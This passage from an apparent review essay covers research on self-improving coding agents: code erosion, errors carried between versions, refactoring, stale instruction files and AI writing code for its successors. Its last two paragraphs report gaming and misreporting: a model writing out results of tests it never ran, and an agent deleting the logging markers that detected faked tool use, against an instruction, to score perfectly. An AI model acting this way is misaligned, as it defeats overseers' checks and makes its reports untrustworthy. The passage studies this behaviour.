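Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning-effort setting. In a standard scaffold, the model solved 68.8% at that setting and 83% at the high setting, so the evolved code helped about as much as raising the model's reasoning effort. The Red Queen machine still can't change the code that scores agents and runs the search, and its reviewers must perform well on examples from outside the loop.

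Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that current self-improving systems typically depend on outside tests, and that most loops without such tests level off quickly.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

An agent's scaffold is a program, and programs often become harder to change as they grow. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having 15 models build 36 programs in stages. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and the code it had written so far, but no record of its earlier conversations.

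One measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function $f$ gets a weight of

$$CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where $CC$ is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than 10 paths. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and 20 paths, and ten functions of 25 lines and two paths each. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 100 together, so erosion is 67%. The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 programs on GitHub.

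Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, and redundant code increased in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding cases to it. The stages also became more expensive, and on average the last cost 2.2 times as much as the first. Later stages involve more code and may be harder anyway, so erosion and redundancy don't explain the whole increase.

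Erosion grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as per recorded change in the human-written ones. The comparison is rough because a stage adds a whole feature, while a recorded change may alter only a few lines. But the human-written programs also eroded less often, in 53% of cases.

Agents told to avoid messy code started with cleaner code, but the instructions generally didn't slow its decline. With such instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which it passed all the tests also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

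Agents can keep track of their earlier code and still reuse it less over time. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), agents' reuse of their own functions fell by 8 to 24 percentage points between the second turn and the last. The agents still read those functions at every turn, but increasingly wrote new versions of them.

### Errors that pass to the next version

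Yampolskiy also worried about bugs that do no immediate harm. They are hard to detect, so he thought they might build up over generations, like mutations, until the software broke down or misjudged its successors.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that comes close to testing this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took 100 series of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each series twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The agents never saw the tests used to judge their work.

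Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. In one series, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, then reused the same logic in the next task and failed. It solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

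Most of the disadvantage came from errors like this one. In 68% of cases, the agents' code already failed an earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. When the earlier work was intact, agents solved the new task without breaking anything 56.6% of the time starting from their own code and 54.3% starting from the developers' code. So over two or three tasks, the way agents write code did no measurable harm as long as the code worked.

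Errors that agents didn't detect stayed in the code and made later work harder, which supports the first half of Yampolskiy's worry. The series were too short to show whether errors eventually reach a critical mass.

A simple defence against losing old abilities is to keep every old test and reject any change that makes one fail. A system can do this without understanding why the change caused the failure, but the rule protects only abilities that someone has written tests for. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such rule, and it accepted changes after which an agent failed tasks its parent had solved. Some of those losses were probably due to chance, since each agent took the tests only once.

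Systems that retrain their weights can pass on errors in another way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe model collapse, in which each generation of models learns partly from the previous generation's output and the outputs become less varied. This could happen even to a system with a perfect self-model, because the fault is in the training data.

### Cleaning up

Programmers deal with untidy code by refactoring, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Agents can do this well when they have detailed instructions. In *CodeTaste* (2026), their changes matched those of human developers by up to 70%. When the agents had to work out for themselves what needed reorganising, the match fell below 8%. There is often more than one good way to reorganise a program, so changes that differ from the developers' aren't always worse.

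Repeatedly asking agents to refactor code doesn't help much. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports that they mostly added code and sometimes reversed their own edits.

Measurements from outside the model are more useful. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) covers 49,240 refactoring runs. In some of them, agents received feedback from a tool that analyses code without running it. Agents mostly made cosmetic edits without this feedback, and the share of runs that improved the code's health score rose by 34 to 39 percentage points when they had it. But agents with the feedback used three to five times as many tokens, and their mistakes were more often in what the code did than in its syntax, so good tests became more important.

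Clean code may mainly save coding agents effort. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made tidy and untidy versions of six programs and gave Claude Code the same 33 tasks in both. It did equally well in each, but in the tidy versions it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool they used to define tidiness. Their agents started every task from a fresh copy, so the experiment doesn't show whether regular cleaning would stop a decline over many rounds.

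Notes about code can also become outdated. Many projects include a file, often named CLAUDE.md, that explains to agents how the program works and how to test it. A self-modifying system could keep a file like this about itself as a simple kind of usable explanation. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes what agents did when such a file was out of date. In 133 runs they followed an outdated path, and in 130 of those they still found the right place, mostly by searching. They mentioned the source of the wrong path in only two runs, and they finished their tasks without correcting the file, though nobody had asked them to correct it. A system that recovers this easily has little reason to notice that its description of itself is wrong.

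Rewriting the notes shortens them only temporarily. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines 1,077 major rewrites of these files. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, but the files then grew as fast as before.

### When AI helps build its successor

AI companies run a much larger loop, in which people and AI agents together produce the next model. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

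That figure measures how much of the coding AI does, not how much better the resulting models are or how well Claude or Anthropic's staff understand them. Claude could write 80% of the code and be able to explain all of it or very little of it. A comparable measure of understanding might be how often Claude or the staff correctly predict the effects of a change to training, or how long they take to find the cause of unexpected behaviour. If results on these measures did not get worse as the models improved, Yampolskiy's prediction would look much less likely.

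Understanding could fall behind partly because there is more code to read. If AI lets an engineer contribute ten times as much code, but the engineer spends the same total time reading code, a piece that used to get an hour will get six minutes. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that the shortfall grows over time, because supervisors who have lost track of a program are worse at noticing when later changes take it in the wrong direction. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

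However, the models that write the code can also help people check it. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself the new editing tool, it also wrote five tests for it. The Red Queen machine produced better reviewers as well as better programmers. AI agents have also translated the weights of a small game-playing network into readable code, and language models have learned to describe the features inside other models. The evidence that models help with documentation is weaker, since agents left outdated notes unchanged.

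Whether these tools keep up may depend on what the system is rewarded for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their machine again with the goal of producing agents that prevented this. To detect fake results, they used markers that the agent's code added to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked the tool use.

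One line of agents first improved its logging to better detect fake test results, then began removing them, and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers used to detect fakes, despite an instruction not to change the markers. The model could still invent test results, but the check no longer detected them.
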